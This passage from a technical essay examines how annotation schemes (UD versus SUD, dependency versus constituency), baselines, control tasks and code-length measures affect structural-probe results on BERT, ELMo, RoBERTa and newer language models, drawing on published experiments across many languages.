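If one probe is trained on UD and another on SUD, scoring each against its own scheme avoids a mismatch between training and scoring, but the two scores still aren't on a common scale.

The choice of tree affects a probe's score partly because it changes the baseline. A simple baseline links every word to the next one, using no grammatical information. On the running sentence, this recovers two of the five UD links and four of the five SUD links, so a UUAS of 80% would be a good result for UD but no better than the baseline for SUD. The difference between the two baselines will usually be smaller over a whole treebank, but the baseline is still substantial. On Hewitt and Manning's Stanford trees, linking neighbouring words gives a UUAS of 48.9%, compared with 82.5% for a probe on the best layer of BERT-large.

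Tree height has the opposite effect. In the running example, the average distance between two words is 1.9 links in UD and 2.3 in SUD, and the largest is 3 in UD and 5 in SUD, so a probe trained on SUD has to fit a wider range of distances with the same kind of matrix.

The choice of labels affects a probe's score when the score counts them. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell pointed out in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected, unlabelled trees, but just over a billion directed trees with one of 36 labels on each link. Halving the number of labels would leave one-sixteenth as many directed, labelled trees. A labelled score is therefore easier to reach by luck under a scheme with fewer labels.

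Schemes also differ in which ambiguities the probe has to resolve. A UD-trained probe has to distinguish the two readings of "tea and milk or lemon", while a SUD-trained one has to recover the order of the auxiliaries in "could have gone". In other cases, the difficulty just moves from one word to another, as Kulmizev and colleagues note. In "She saw the man in the garden", the word that is hard to attach is "garden" in UD and "in" in SUD. Accuracy figures for prepositions alone therefore measure different things in the two schemes.

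Even with the scheme fixed, the score depends on how researchers train the matrix. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the formula for predicted distance but replaced the loss with a standard one from parsing. The new loss compares the total predicted length of the gold tree with that of the minimum spanning tree, so the matrix only has to place linked words near each other and other words farther apart. They trained both versions on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using UD treebanks. The parsing version had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the original probe had a higher rank correlation of distances in all nine.

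Each version did best on the measure closest to its training target, which the researchers found unsurprising. We therefore can't say how much syntax is in BERT without choosing a measure. That choice could also affect whether UD or SUD ranks higher, because the original loss uses every distance in the table above, while the parsing loss does not require the exact values.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

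Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how much of a probe's score comes from its own training. They built control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising words. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag in every sentence. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "garden" were assigned the third rule, its correct "head" would always be the final word.

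Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are some of the results for the first layer of ELMo above its word embeddings, with gold links from the Stanford scheme:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Head of each word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
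| Head of each word, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Head of each word, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix. A probe with a hidden layer is more flexible and finds heads more accurately (92.3%), but it learns the meaningless rules slightly better than the real heads, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

Using selectivity instead of accuracy does not change the gap between a probe's UD and SUD scores. The control rules depend only on the words, so for the same sentences the control task is identical under both schemes. If a probe found 85% of UD heads and 80% of SUD heads, and scored 75% on the control, its selectivity would be 10 points for UD and 5 for SUD, which is the same 5-point gap as in accuracy.

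Researchers have also questioned control tasks for other reasons. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

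Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch them in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still outperform this control, so position can't be the whole explanation for their success. A control for the annotation scheme would similarly have to keep the properties that make one tree easier than another, such as height and link length,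 and scramble the rest.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Another check is to probe a network with random weights. Hewitt and Manning passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained layer of the same type and size as ELMo's own. Their structural probe reached a UUAS of 59.8% on this layer, against 77.0% on ELMo's first trained layer. The random layer has learned no grammar, but it mixes information from neighbouring words and preserves much of their identity. This is enough for the probe to beat the 48.9% scored by simply linking each word to the next.

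Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for parts of speech was almost as accurate on the random layer (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). Its selectivity was lower on the random layer (20.6 versus 31.4), which suggests that the probe depended more on recognising individual words there.

This baseline is more useful than a control task for comparing schemes, because its score changes with the gold trees. If short links make SUD easier, they should help the random network too, so subtracting its score removes some of that advantage. But the margin depends on which baseline researchers subtract. BERT-large's 82.5% is 33.6 points above the next-word method and 22.7 above the random layer. A trained model also has less room to improve on a scheme with a high baseline.

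### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to reach it. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If the probe gives a label a probability of 50%, sending it takes one bit, and at 90% it takes about 0.15 bits.

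The receiver also needs the probe, so the message length has to account for it. The easier of their two methods does this indirectly. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, both sides train a probe on them, and the sender uses it to encode the next portion. They retrain on the larger set and repeat until all the labels have been sent. If the hidden states have a simple relation to the labels, the probe learns it early and the total message is short. The other method explicitly counts the bits needed for the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

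Code length corrects a misleading accuracy result at ELMo's embedding layer. A flexible probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags needed 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. For dependency labels, accuracy on ELMo's first layer was 94.0% with trained weights and 90.3% with random weights, while the code lengths were 74 and 106 kilobits.

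Comparisons across formalisms must account for differences between the tasks. On the same trained layer, constituent labels took 570 kilobits to encode, nearly eight times as many as dependency labels, but the constituent dataset had about nine times as many items. Per item, constituent labels took fewer bits than dependency labels (about 0.32 against 0.37). The constituent task also had fewer labels (30 against 49) and far more training data, both of which make it easier to reach a low number of bits per item. Both tasks gave the probe the phrase or pair of words and required only its label, so they did not test whether ELMo's hidden states favour one choice of heads over another.

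Researchers could measure the bits needed to encode whole UD and SUD trees, given the same hidden states. Some of the difference would come from the trees themselves, because a scheme that follows simple rules compresses well with almost any hidden states. A random network could help estimate that part, but the result would still be a number of bits relative to one scheme or the other.

### Sentences made of nonsense

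A probe might also use meaning in place of grammar, for example by linking "garden" to "slept" because gardens are plausible places to sleep. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on normal UD sentences and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences. They made these by taking the test sentences of an English UD treebank and replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words in matching forms, as in "I povicated your briticists very much". They kept the gold trees and grammatical words such as "I" and "your".

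The parsing-style probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 UUAS points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline without context. The structural probe is scored by rank correlation. On that measure, BERT's lead over the most common tree for each sentence length fell by 53%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 achieved by linking neighbouring words.

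This is good evidence that the probes use cues from vocabulary, but it is less clear how much of the drop reflects the models, because the invented words were new to both the models and the probes. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the weakness may lie in the probes. They say a fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense, but they did not have enough invented words to do this. No one appears to have repeated the test on models from 2025 or 2026.

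The gold trees in this test still follow UD, and the same replacements might lower a probe's score more or less under another scheme. If invented words replaced "slept" and "garden" in the running sentence, UD would link the two invented words directly, while SUD would link each of them to the real word "in".

### What distorts the scores on larger models

More recent probes use more of the treebank's annotation than the original structural probe did. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, introduced the Polar Probe, which predicts the direction and label of each link as well as the undirected tree. It keeps the structural probe's distance loss and adds a loss based on angles, which trains the vectors between linked words to point the same way when the relation is the same and at right angles when it differs. They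 report that it outperforms the structural probe nearly twofold. Some of that gain is expected, because the structural probe receives no labels in training.

The geometry that a Polar Probe looks for depends on the names of the relations. SUD uses the label "comp:obj" for both the link between a verb and its object and the link between a preposition and its noun, so a Polar Probe trained on SUD would have to make the two links parallel. UD labels the first link "obj" and the second "case", so a Polar Probe trained on UD would have to make them perpendicular.

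Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested both probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Mistral and Llama are causal models from 2023, much larger than BERT but old by current standards. They trained the probes on an English UD treebank and measured how often the probes recovered a gold link, ignoring its direction and label. They also generated 80,000 simple sentences so they could vary one property at a time.

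The distance between two words in the sentence had the largest effect on accuracy. Inserting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks", reduced accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 once the words were three positions apart. Links deep in the tree were also harder for the probe. When the head was ten links below the root, a trained probe did no better than the raw hidden states. The predictability of the words made little difference.

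Diego-Simón and colleagues take the weak effect of predictability as a sign that the probes should generalise well to nonsensical sentences. This is hard to reconcile with the Jabberwocky results, although an unexpected real word is quite a different input from an invented one.

The probes failed on some very easy sentences. On sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe gave more wrong parses than right ones and tended to attach the verb to both "mouse" and "cat". It did worse when the two nouns agreed in number, so that either could have been the subject, and worse still when the verb had the wrong form. The researchers suggest that this may be because most links in the training treebank connect adjacent words, because the models store syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or because the models don't fully encode the structure. BERT-large, which uses context on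 both sides, reduced the problem somewhat. Both probes still recovered links far more accurately than a baseline that used only word positions.

Some of these errors might change with the scheme. "Cat" is two links from "moves" in UD and three in SUD, where "by" links "cat" to "mouse". A SUD-trained probe would learn to place "cat" farther from the verb, which might reduce the confusion. The study used only UD, so it can't show whether this would happen.

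Compared with UD, SUD has the advantage of shorter links but the disadvantage of deeper heads. In the running sentence, the average head is 0.4 links below the root in UD and 1.2 in SUD. A raw difference in scores depends partly on how these two effects balance in a given language. Kulmizev and colleagues found that BERT and ELMo fit UD better in most of their languages, despite UD's longer links.

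## Do models fit content-word dependencies better than function-word dependencies?

Kulmizev and colleagues (2020) ran what is still the most direct test of whether hidden states fit UD or SUD better. UD fit better, but this could be because its trees are shallower than SUD's rather than because of its choice of heads.

### UD against SUD in 13 languages

The experiment used UD treebanks for 13 languages, ranging from 3,664 sentences (Turkish) to 48,814 (Russian), and the SUD conversions of the same sentences. It tested multilingual BERT, a single network that Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. It also tested a separate ELMo model for each language, each trained on only about 20 million words.

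Kulmizev and colleagues trained a distance probe and a depth probe for every language, layer and scheme, combined the probes' predictions into a directed tree, and calculated the UAS on test sentences. They also trained probes on a weighted average of all layers, which usually gave the best scores. BERT reached more than 79 UAS in some languages, while ELMo's best score was 65, in Hindi.

Averaged over the languages, UD scored higher from layer 3 of BERT upwards, by 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points in the weighted average. The difference in the weighted average was statistically significant for both BERT and ELMo. In Italian and Japanese, UD scored at least 10 points higher in BERT's middle layers.

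Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish were exceptions. According to the paper's results section, all three fit SUD better, mostly in BERT's first four and last two layers. In layers 7 and 8, where single-layer probes work best, the gap shrinks for Basque and Turkish and almost vanishes for Finnish. According to the conclusion, however, only Basque fits SUD better, and Finnish, Turkish and Korean show no clear preference. Both can be true, since an advantage in the first and last layers may disappear when the layers are averaged.

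One result in the paper fits neither description. The discussion of treebank size gives BERT's Turkish scores as 52 for UD and 43 for SUD, a nine-point lead for UD. This is probably a mistake, but there is no table to check it against, because the paper shows its scores by language and layer only as plots, even in the appendix. If the lead were real, it would matter a good deal, because Turkish trees are almost equally tall in the two schemes and tree height could hardly explain it.

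### Content words or shallow trees?

One explanation for UD's higher scores is that BERT and ELMo organise sentences around direct links between content words, as UD does. The other is that UD's trees are shallower, and a structural probe recovers shallow trees more accurately regardless of which linguistic relations they represent.

Kulmizev and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how much taller a language's SUD trees are than its UD trees and how far UD leads SUD in that language. The table shows the languages whose results they describe individually. For Finnish and Turkish, it follows the paper's conclusion. Adpositions are prepositions and postpositions.

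| Language | Adpositions | Auxiliaries | Extra height in SUD | Better fit to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% | 14% | 3.78 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Hindi | 22% | 9% | 3.16 | UD, clearly |
| Chinese | 5% | 3% | 2.26 | UD, clearly |
| Hebrew | 14% | 2% | 2.23 | UD, clearly |
| Italian | 14% | 5% | 2.07 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Russian | 10% | 1% | 1.03 | UD, by about 2 points |
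| Finnish | 2% | 7% | 0.80 | Neither |
| Basque | 2% | 13% | 0.69 | SUD |
| Turkish | 3% | 2% | 0.36 | Neither |
| Korean | 2% | 0% | 0.21 | Neither |

With a correlation of 0.82, height differences statistically account for about two-thirds of the variation between languages. But SUD trees are taller largely because SUD puts function words between content words. Across all 13 languages, the paper's treebank statistics give a correlation of about 0.9 between the share of adpositions and the extra height. A language with many adpositions therefore has SUD trees much taller than its UD trees, and also many places where UD links content words directly and SUD does not, so both explanations predict the correlation with height.

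Chinese provides the best evidence that tree height explains the preference for UD. UD clearly does better there, and although Chinese has few adpositions or auxiliaries, its SUD trees are much taller than its UD trees, presumably because of other function words and chained coordination. Basque is the best counterexample, because SUD does better there even though UD trees are shallower on average in all 13 languages. A bias towards shallow trees could not produce that result on its own. Kulmizev and colleagues suggest that auxiliaries are so important in Basque that SUD makes some of its structure easier to probe. Each of these cases is a single language, though.

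UD scored higher than SUD for nearly every part of speech in both models, with pronouns the main exception. The gaps were largest for function words, which is partly expected because SUD gives prepositions the hard attachment decisions that UD gives nouns. But UD did not lose on nouns what it gained on prepositions, so moving the difficulty from one word to another doesn't fully explain the gaps. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that direct links between content words give higher accuracy overall.

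Determiners, however, are among the categories with the largest gaps, even though both schemes attach "the" to "garden". The choice of head for that link therefore can't explain why a SUD-trained probe finds it less often. But the link is deeper in the SUD tree, where "the" is four links below the root instead of two as in UD. The gap looks like an effect of tree shape, though Kulmizev and colleagues do not discuss this.

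The SUD probe was also slightly better at finding the root of a sentence and the words attached directly to it, which is where the two schemes differ on "has" and "slept". If BERT placed main verbs above auxiliaries, the UD probe should have done better there. This is only moderate evidence against the content-word explanation, because many sentences have no auxiliary or copula for the schemes to treat differently. The two probes were equally accurate on sentences of up to 10 words, but the SUD probe fell behind as sentences grew longer.

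Two further checks rule out less than they might seem to. In the first, Kulmizev and colleagues cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the Turkish one, and the gap between UD and SUD barely changed. So treebank size doesn't explain the differences between languages. It couldn't have explained UD's lead within a language anyway, because both schemes annotate the same sentences.

In the second check, the researchers tested whether SUD trees are simply harder to predict. They trained full parsers on each scheme with UDify, a system that adjusts BERT's own weights during training. The average UAS was 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD. When the relation labels also had to be right, UD scored 86.5 and SUD 86.8. Neither difference was significant.

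This makes it unlikely that SUD trees are much harder to predict in general, but they could still be harder for a structural probe. Unlike the probe, UDify can reorganise BERT's hidden states, and it scores the possible heads of each word without having to make distances between vectors match distances in a tree. If tall trees are a problem specifically for the linear distance probe, we would still expect a near-tie between full parsers.

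Depth in the tree lowers probe scores even when the scheme stays the same, as Diego-Simón and colleagues found with UD. Some of their test sentences had nested clauses, such as "The cat that the fox chases moves". "Fox" and "chases" are adjacent, and adding another clause of the same kind puts the innermost subject and verb deeper in the tree but keeps them adjacent. Accuracy on the link between them fell as nesting increased. The model itself, rather than the probe, may cause this drop by storing deeply embedded links less clearly. UD's lead would then reflect a real property of the model, but one related to depth rather than content words.

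Sentences whose trees have the same height in both schemes could separate the explanations. In "She has slept", the tree has a height of 1 in both, but the root is "slept" in UD and "has" in SUD. If UD kept its lead on sentences like this, shallowness could not be the reason. Kulmizev and colleagues plot the accuracy gap against the height difference for each sentence, but do not report a separate score for trees of equal height. They also do not test an untrained network, which would show how much of UD's lead appears without any learned grammar.

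The 2020 result also seems to depend on using a trained probe. In *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, Jian and Reddy (2022) built English trees directly from BERT's attention weights. These trees matched SUD much better than UD, with a UUAS of 59.0 against 46.4. Jian and Reddy noted the conflict with the 2020 result and suggested that the two methods may recover different kinds of linguistic information.

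The 2020 experiment shows that this kind of probe fits UD better in most of the languages tested. The results for determiners and roots, and the effect of depth, make tree shape the more likely reason, though they do not rule out some real preference for links between content words.

### Are function-word heads easier to learn?

Before anyone probed BERT, researchers had asked a similar question about parsers, and many of them expected function-word heads to be easier to learn.

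In *Universal Dependencies are hard to parse*, Rehbein, Steen and colleagues (2017) tested this on 15 languages by changing three UD conventions, making copulas and prepositions heads and turning coordinations into chains. They trained three parsers of different designs on the original and converted treebanks, and left function words out of the scoring so that the same number of words counted in both versions. With all three changes, every parser improved in 12 of the 15 languages. Persian gained most, by 2.8 to 3.9 points, while scores for Turkish fell with every parser.

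These parsing results are almost the reverse of the probing results. Italian parsers gained 1.6 to 3.2 points from the converted trees, yet the BERT probe favoured UD in Italian by 10 points or more. Turkish parsers did better with UD, while the Turkish probe favoured SUD in some layers and neither scheme overall. The conversions differed (Rehbein's team did not convert ordinary auxiliaries), but a general difference in learnability seems unlikely to explain both patterns.

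Changing one convention at a time also gives a less tidy picture than "function-word heads are easier". These are the scores of one of the three parsers, which builds the tree step by step:

| Language | Original UD | Copulas as heads | Prepositions as heads | Chained coordination | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Italian | 84.3 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
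| Spanish | 78.6 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Persian | 80.5 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 84.2 |

In English, Italian and Spanish, the change to coordination alone produces nearly the whole gain. In Persian, copulas matter most. Converting UD to SUD also rearranges coordinations, so we cannot attribute a difference between the two complete schemes to function words alone. This limit also applies to the comparison on BERT.

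UD's treatment of coordination can also be easier or harder to learn depending on the alternative it is compared with. Wisniewski and Lacroix tested seven changes to UD separately in up to 38 languages, and UD gave better scores in 58.1% of their 222 comparisons. UD did better in only a quarter of the languages for copulas, but it usually did better for coordination, by 8.1 points in Latin. Their alternative for coordination made the conjunction the head of all the coordinated words, whereas Rehbein's team used a chain.

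*Should Have, Would Have, Could Have* (de Lhoneux and Nivre, 2016) examined whether UD parsing improves when auxiliaries are heads. According to Wisniewski and Lacroix, overall accuracy fell. *Comparing learnability of two dependency schemes* (Tuora, Przepiórkowski and Leczkowski, 2021), the most direct parser comparison of the complete UD and SUD schemes, found that SUD tends to be easier to learn, though the result depends on the parser and the corpus.

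Researchers have often attributed the advantage of function-word heads to their shorter links. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026) points out that reversing a link does not change its length. The shortening comes from other words that attach elsewhere as a result. In the running sentence, UD links "slept" to "garden", three words later, while SUD links it to "in", the next word.

But shorter links do not explain the parsing results. Rehbein and colleagues found no significant relation between the change in link length and the change in accuracy for any of their parsers. In Wisniewski and Lacroix's comparisons, choosing the scheme with shorter links would have picked the better one only 43.6% of the time, which is below chance. Link length also did not explain the differences between UD and SUD probes on BERT. The average link lengths there were close, at 3.14 and 3.00 words, so this result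 does not contradict the finding that a probe is less accurate on long links.

Rehbein and colleagues had more success explaining changes in accuracy by the predictability of direction. If a type of dependent always follows its head, a parser has less to learn than if it can come on either side. They measured uncertainty about direction as entropy, and changes in entropy were significantly related to changes in accuracy for all three parsers. The conversion made direction more predictable in Persian, where accuracy rose, and less predictable in Turkish, where it fell. The BERT study did not measure entropy, so we don't know whether it would help explain the probe scores.

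The pair "has slept" may also lack a natural head. In *What Should/Do/Can LSTMs Learn When Parsing Auxiliary Verb Constructions?*, de Lhoneux, Stymne and Nivre (2020) used Tesnière's idea of the nucleus to examine whether a neural parser learns the same things about such a pair as about a single finite verb, including agreement and whether the verb takes an object. They concluded that parsers might benefit from a recursive layer, a component that combines the vectors of words the parser has already linked. A language model could spread the information about a verb group over both words. A probe that must place one word above the other would not detect this under either scheme.

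### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of UD and SUD probes on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, which trained structural probes on 13 causal models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. All the probes learned UD distances for English.

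The choice of scheme affects its argument as well. The study compares questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the UD parse that the study assumes, the embedded subject ("him" or "he") is one link from the embedded verb in all three questions. But the probes placed the two words farther apart in the second question than in the first, and closer together in the third. The study explains this with phases, which in Minimalism are sections of a sentence that the grammar completes one at a time.

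SUD, however, treats the infinitive marker "to" as a head. Converting the assumed parse to SUD would put "to" between "him" and "eat", making them two links apart, so SUD already predicts the larger distance in the second question. It does not predict the smaller distance in the third, where the subject and verb are one link apart, as in the first. It also would not easily explain the result of the study's intervention. The researchers replaced the model's internal state for the main verb ("see", "expect" or "think") with its state for a different main verb, without changing the sentence. In 8 of the 13 models, this changed the subject–verb distance and the distance between "what" and the embedded subject in opposite directions.

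Running the same probes with SUD would take little time or effort. Training and testing them on all 13 models took less than two hours on one GPU, and their English training treebank already has a SUD version, which Kulmizev and colleagues used in 2020.

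## Do models represent dependencies or constituents?

UD and SUD are both dependency schemes, so comparing them can't show whether models fit dependencies or constituents better. Simple probes can recover both kinds of tree from BERT-era models. No experiment has shown that these models fit one kind better in general, because the studies that found a better fit compared the two kinds on different corpora, or used measures that are easier to predict for one kind than the other.

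### How researchers probe for phrases

A structural probe needs a vector for every node in the tree, but many nodes in a constituency tree are phrases, and the model has no separate hidden state for a phrase such as "in the garden". Researchers have worked around this problem in three ways.

The simplest way to probe for constituents, which Voita and Titov used, is to mark where a phrase begins and ends and have the probe predict the phrase's label. This can't show whether the hidden states reveal which words form a phrase, because the researcher has already given the probe that information.

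In another method, the probe takes two words and predicts the label of their lowest common ancestor, the smallest phrase that contains both. In "She has slept in the garden", the label is NP for "the" and "garden", PP for "in" and "garden", and S for "She" and "garden". Pairing "garden" with either "slept" or "has" gives VP, although the smallest phrase is a different verb phrase in each case, so the label alone doesn't determine the tree.

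The third method turns the whole tree into one label per word. For constituency, the label records how many phrases the word shares with the next word (as a change from the previous count), the smallest phrase they share, and any phrase that the word forms alone. For dependencies, the label can simply record where the head is and what the relation is:

| Word | Constituency label | UD label |
|---|---|---|
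| She | 1, S; alone: NP | 2 to the right, nsubj |
| has | +1, VP | 1 to the right, aux |
| slept | +1, VP | root |
| in | +1, PP | 2 to the right, case |
| the | +1, NP | 1 to the right, det |
| garden | (last word) | 3 to the left, obl |

A program can rebuild the full tree from either column, so a probe that only assigns labels to words can produce both kinds of tree. But the columns aren't equally hard to predict, because each constituency label concerns only a word and its neighbour, while the UD label for "garden" requires the probe to find a word three positions away.

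### Phrases in RoBERTa

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, used the second and third methods on the English Penn Treebank. They also added a chunking task, in which the probe says whether each word begins, continues, ends or alone makes up the smallest phrase around it. All their probes were linear classifiers. They tested four models from 2018 and 2019, and these are the results for RoBERTa:

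| Task | Score | Lead over an untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest common ancestor | 84.4 | 26.5 |
| Chunking, positions only | 95.9 | 27.3 |
| Chunking, with phrase labels | 90.7 | 38.7 |
| Full tree (labelled F1) | 82.6 | 31.2 |

The first three scores are accuracies. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of gold phrases that the probe finds. The untrained network's F1 of 51.4 is high for a model that has learned nothing about word order. Single words are also informative, since a probe given only the left word of each pair predicted the correct ancestor 66.5% of the time. Even so, the gap between trained and untrained networks is wide on every task.

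To check that the probes weren't relying on meaning, Arps and colleagues replaced up to two-thirds of the words with other real words, producing sentences such as "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls". Accuracy on common ancestors fell to 73.7%, but the lead over the untrained network stayed almost the same, at 25.2 points. The drop is smaller than in Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's Jabberwocky experiment, and Arps and colleagues point out that their replacement words were familiar to the models, whereas the Jabberwocky words were invented. Their test isn't purely about constituency, because they chose each replacement by its part of speech and its dependency relations, so which nonsense sentences counted as grammatical depended on a dependency treebank.

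RoBERTa's 82.6 is not comparable to the 82.5 that Hewitt and Manning obtained for dependency links in BERT-large, because the first figure counts labelled phrases and the second counts unlabelled links. The baselines, models and probes also differ.

Arps and colleagues preferred constituency trees partly because they contain more structure. To compare them with dependency trees on the Penn Treebank, they converted each dependency tree into brackets, one for each word together with everything below it. They found 97% of the dependency brackets in the constituency trees, but only 54% of the constituency brackets in the dependency trees.

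The 54% figure depends on the dependency scheme, which was a version of Stanford Dependencies. The Penn-style tree of the running sentence has five phrases of two or more words. The UD tree contains two of them ("in the garden" and the whole sentence), a basic Stanford tree contains three, and the SUD tree contains four. So how many phrases a dependency tree leaves out depends largely on which words the scheme treats as heads.

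### Why different corpora could not settle the matter

In 2019, Ian Tenney and colleagues found that probes labelled dependencies more accurately than constituents, but in 2020, David Vilares and colleagues found that vectors from BERT and ELMo were particularly effective for constituency parsing. As Alzetta and colleagues note, each study used different corpora for dependencies and constituents. Any difference in scores could therefore come from sentence length, genre, the amount of training data or the consistency of the annotators.

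Vilares and colleagues had a reason to expect BERT to represent constituents better than dependencies. BERT is trained to fill in blanks, and a blank between a determiner and a noun is probably an adjective inside a noun phrase. This training task might therefore be closer to identifying phrases than to identifying dependencies.

Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023), in *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, looked for this advantage in more languages, using 13 UD treebanks and 10 constituency treebanks. They converted both kinds of tree into one label per word and trained a single linear layer to predict the labels from four multilingual models, whose weights were frozen. Scores for heads and scores for phrases can't be compared directly, so they measured how much each pretrained model reduced errors relative to the same network with random weights.

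In multilingual BERT, the average reduction was about 45% for constituency and 21% for UD. However, the model's training data included all 10 constituency languages but lacked 6 of the 13 UD languages, among them Skolt Sami and Ancient Greek. Excluding those six raises the UD figure to about a third, but the remaining languages still differ in how much training text they had. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found no clear evidence for either formalism over the other.

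Basque and Chinese are the only languages in both sets. These error reductions follow from the published scores, and the UD range covers three ways of turning a dependency tree into labels:

| Language and model | Constituency | UD |
|---|---|---|
| Basque, multilingual BERT | 36% | 26–34% |
| Basque, XLM-RoBERTa | 20% | 17–29% |
| Chinese, multilingual BERT | 48% | 23–35% |
| Chinese, XLM-RoBERTa | 41% | 14–16% |

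In Basque, where the two treebanks are of similar size, how the labels are written matters as much as the formalism. Constituency does better in Chinese, but the Chinese constituency treebank has 50,734 trees and the UD treebank has 4,997. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues argue that treebank size has little effect on their error reductions, so the Chinese result may reflect a real advantage for constituency, but we can't tell because the two treebanks contain different sentences.

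### The same sentences with both analyses

Alzetta and colleagues removed that problem. Their collection, Parallel Trees, has 87,376 sentences in 10 languages, and each sentence has both a UD tree and a constituency tree. They kept a sentence only if both treebanks divided it into the same words. The number of sentences per language ranges from 923 in Indonesian to 18,509 in French. Five of the languages are Romance, and English is not included.

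Their experiment used a linear probe to predict four numbers about each tree, rather than the tree itself: its maximum depth, the average and maximum length of its links or phrases, and the average length of its clauses. The probe saw only one vector per sentence, taken from the special marker that BERT puts at the start of every input. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the sentence. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and gold values.

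For the running sentence, three of these properties have the following values. Alzetta and colleagues did not use SUD, but it helps to see where it would fall:

| Property | UD | SUD | Penn-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest depth | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Longest link or phrase, in words | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average clause length, in words | 6 | 6 | 6 |

SUD is closer in depth to the constituency tree than to UD. A difference between UD and constituency in this experiment could therefore come from how UD treats function words rather than from phrases.

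On the full set of sentences, multilingual BERT's vectors predicted the constituency values better in six languages (Dutch, French, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese and Vietnamese) and the UD values better in four (Catalan, Icelandic, Spanish and Turkish). The gaps were mostly small, especially in French, Portuguese and Turkish. On the longest tenth of the sentences, the vectors predicted the UD values better in seven languages, the same four plus French, Indonesian and Portuguese. On the shortest tenth, which values they predicted better depended on the layer.

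A BERT with random weights scored only slightly lower than the trained one, and its vectors predicted constituency better than UD throughout, although barely in Turkish and Indonesian. Because the random model had learned no grammar, at least part of the constituency advantage must come from the numbers being predicted, some of which are easier to guess from superficial properties such as sentence length. In Italian, for instance, the average phrase is more than four times as long in the longest sentences as in the shortest (7.95 words against 1.86), while the average dependency link is less than twice as long (2.90 against 1.67).

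A useful comparison would measure how much training improves the predictions for each formalism. In the four languages where the trained model gave better predictions for UD, training must have helped UD more, because the random model gave better predictions for the other formalism. Alzetta and colleagues chose not to compare the trained and random models' performance, so they don't report how much training helped each formalism in the other six languages.

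Depth shows how much one project's conventions can affect the result:

| Language | Average words | Depth in UD | Depth in constituency trees | Better predicted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 33.8 | 5.45 | 15.25 | UD |
| Spanish | 32.8 | 5.47 | 15.48 | UD |
| Italian | 22.4 | 4.57 | 8.65 | Constituency |
| French | 31.0 | 4.91 | 6.09 | Constituency |
| Portuguese | 25.4 | 4.92 | 5.50 | Constituency |

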